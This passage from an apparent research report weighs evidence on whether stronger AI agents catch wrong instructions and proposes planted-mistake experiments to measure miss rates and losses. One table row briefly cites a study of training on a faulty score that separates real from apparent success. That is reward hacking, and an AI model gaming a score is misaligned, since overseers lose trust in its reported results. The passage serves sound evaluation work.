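|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt incidents | The model | How often harm occurs | Directly for misses, hardly at all for losses |
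| Pan and colleagues | Ability | The result of a wrong objective | Directly for losses, not at all for misses |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model and the size of the task | Failures on hidden tests | Partly, because the specification was correct |
| Beigi and colleagues | Training on a faulty score | Real and apparent success | Partly, for one kind of ability |
| Automation experiments | How much the machine does | People's performance | Weakly, because the machine's ability stays the same |
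| DORA surveys | Reported AI use | Reported speed and instability | Weakly |
| Amazon's review | Nothing under the researcher's control | Causes of particular outages | Very weakly |
| Incident counts | Use, models, access and reporting together | Published reports | Hardly at all |

Multiplying a miss rate from the rebuilt incidents by a loss from the traffic simulation would not fill the gap, because the tasks are too different and the mistakes that a good agent misses may be the more damaging ones.

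### Data that would answer it

A firm could plant wrong instructions in a test copy of its systems and test an old and a new model on them, each with narrow and with wide permissions. For each instruction, it would note whether the agent objected, whether a person caught the error, and how many records the agent changed before it stopped. The results would show how much of any difference in losses came from the model and how much from the permissions.

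The experiment would need about 430 planted mistakes for each combination of model and permissions to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence. The average loss per miss is harder to estimate, because an agent that misses 5% of 430 mistakes produces only about 21 misses, and one very expensive miss could dominate the result.

A test copy can't show how operators behave once they trust an agent. For that, firms would need to keep records of real work: the instructions they issued, the errors that agents and people caught, the loss from each error that got through (even if it was zero), and the agent's permissions and supervision at the time. Researchers could then compare firms that only upgraded their model with firms that also widened its access. Careful firms may be more likely to leave access unchanged, so a large company could get a less biased answer by randomly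 choosing which teams receive the new model first.

Even these records would leave out wrong instructions that nobody recognised. The firm could estimate their number by checking a random sample of finished jobs, including those that appeared to go well. If one job in 100 contained a wrong instruction, a thorough check of 1,000 jobs would find about ten.
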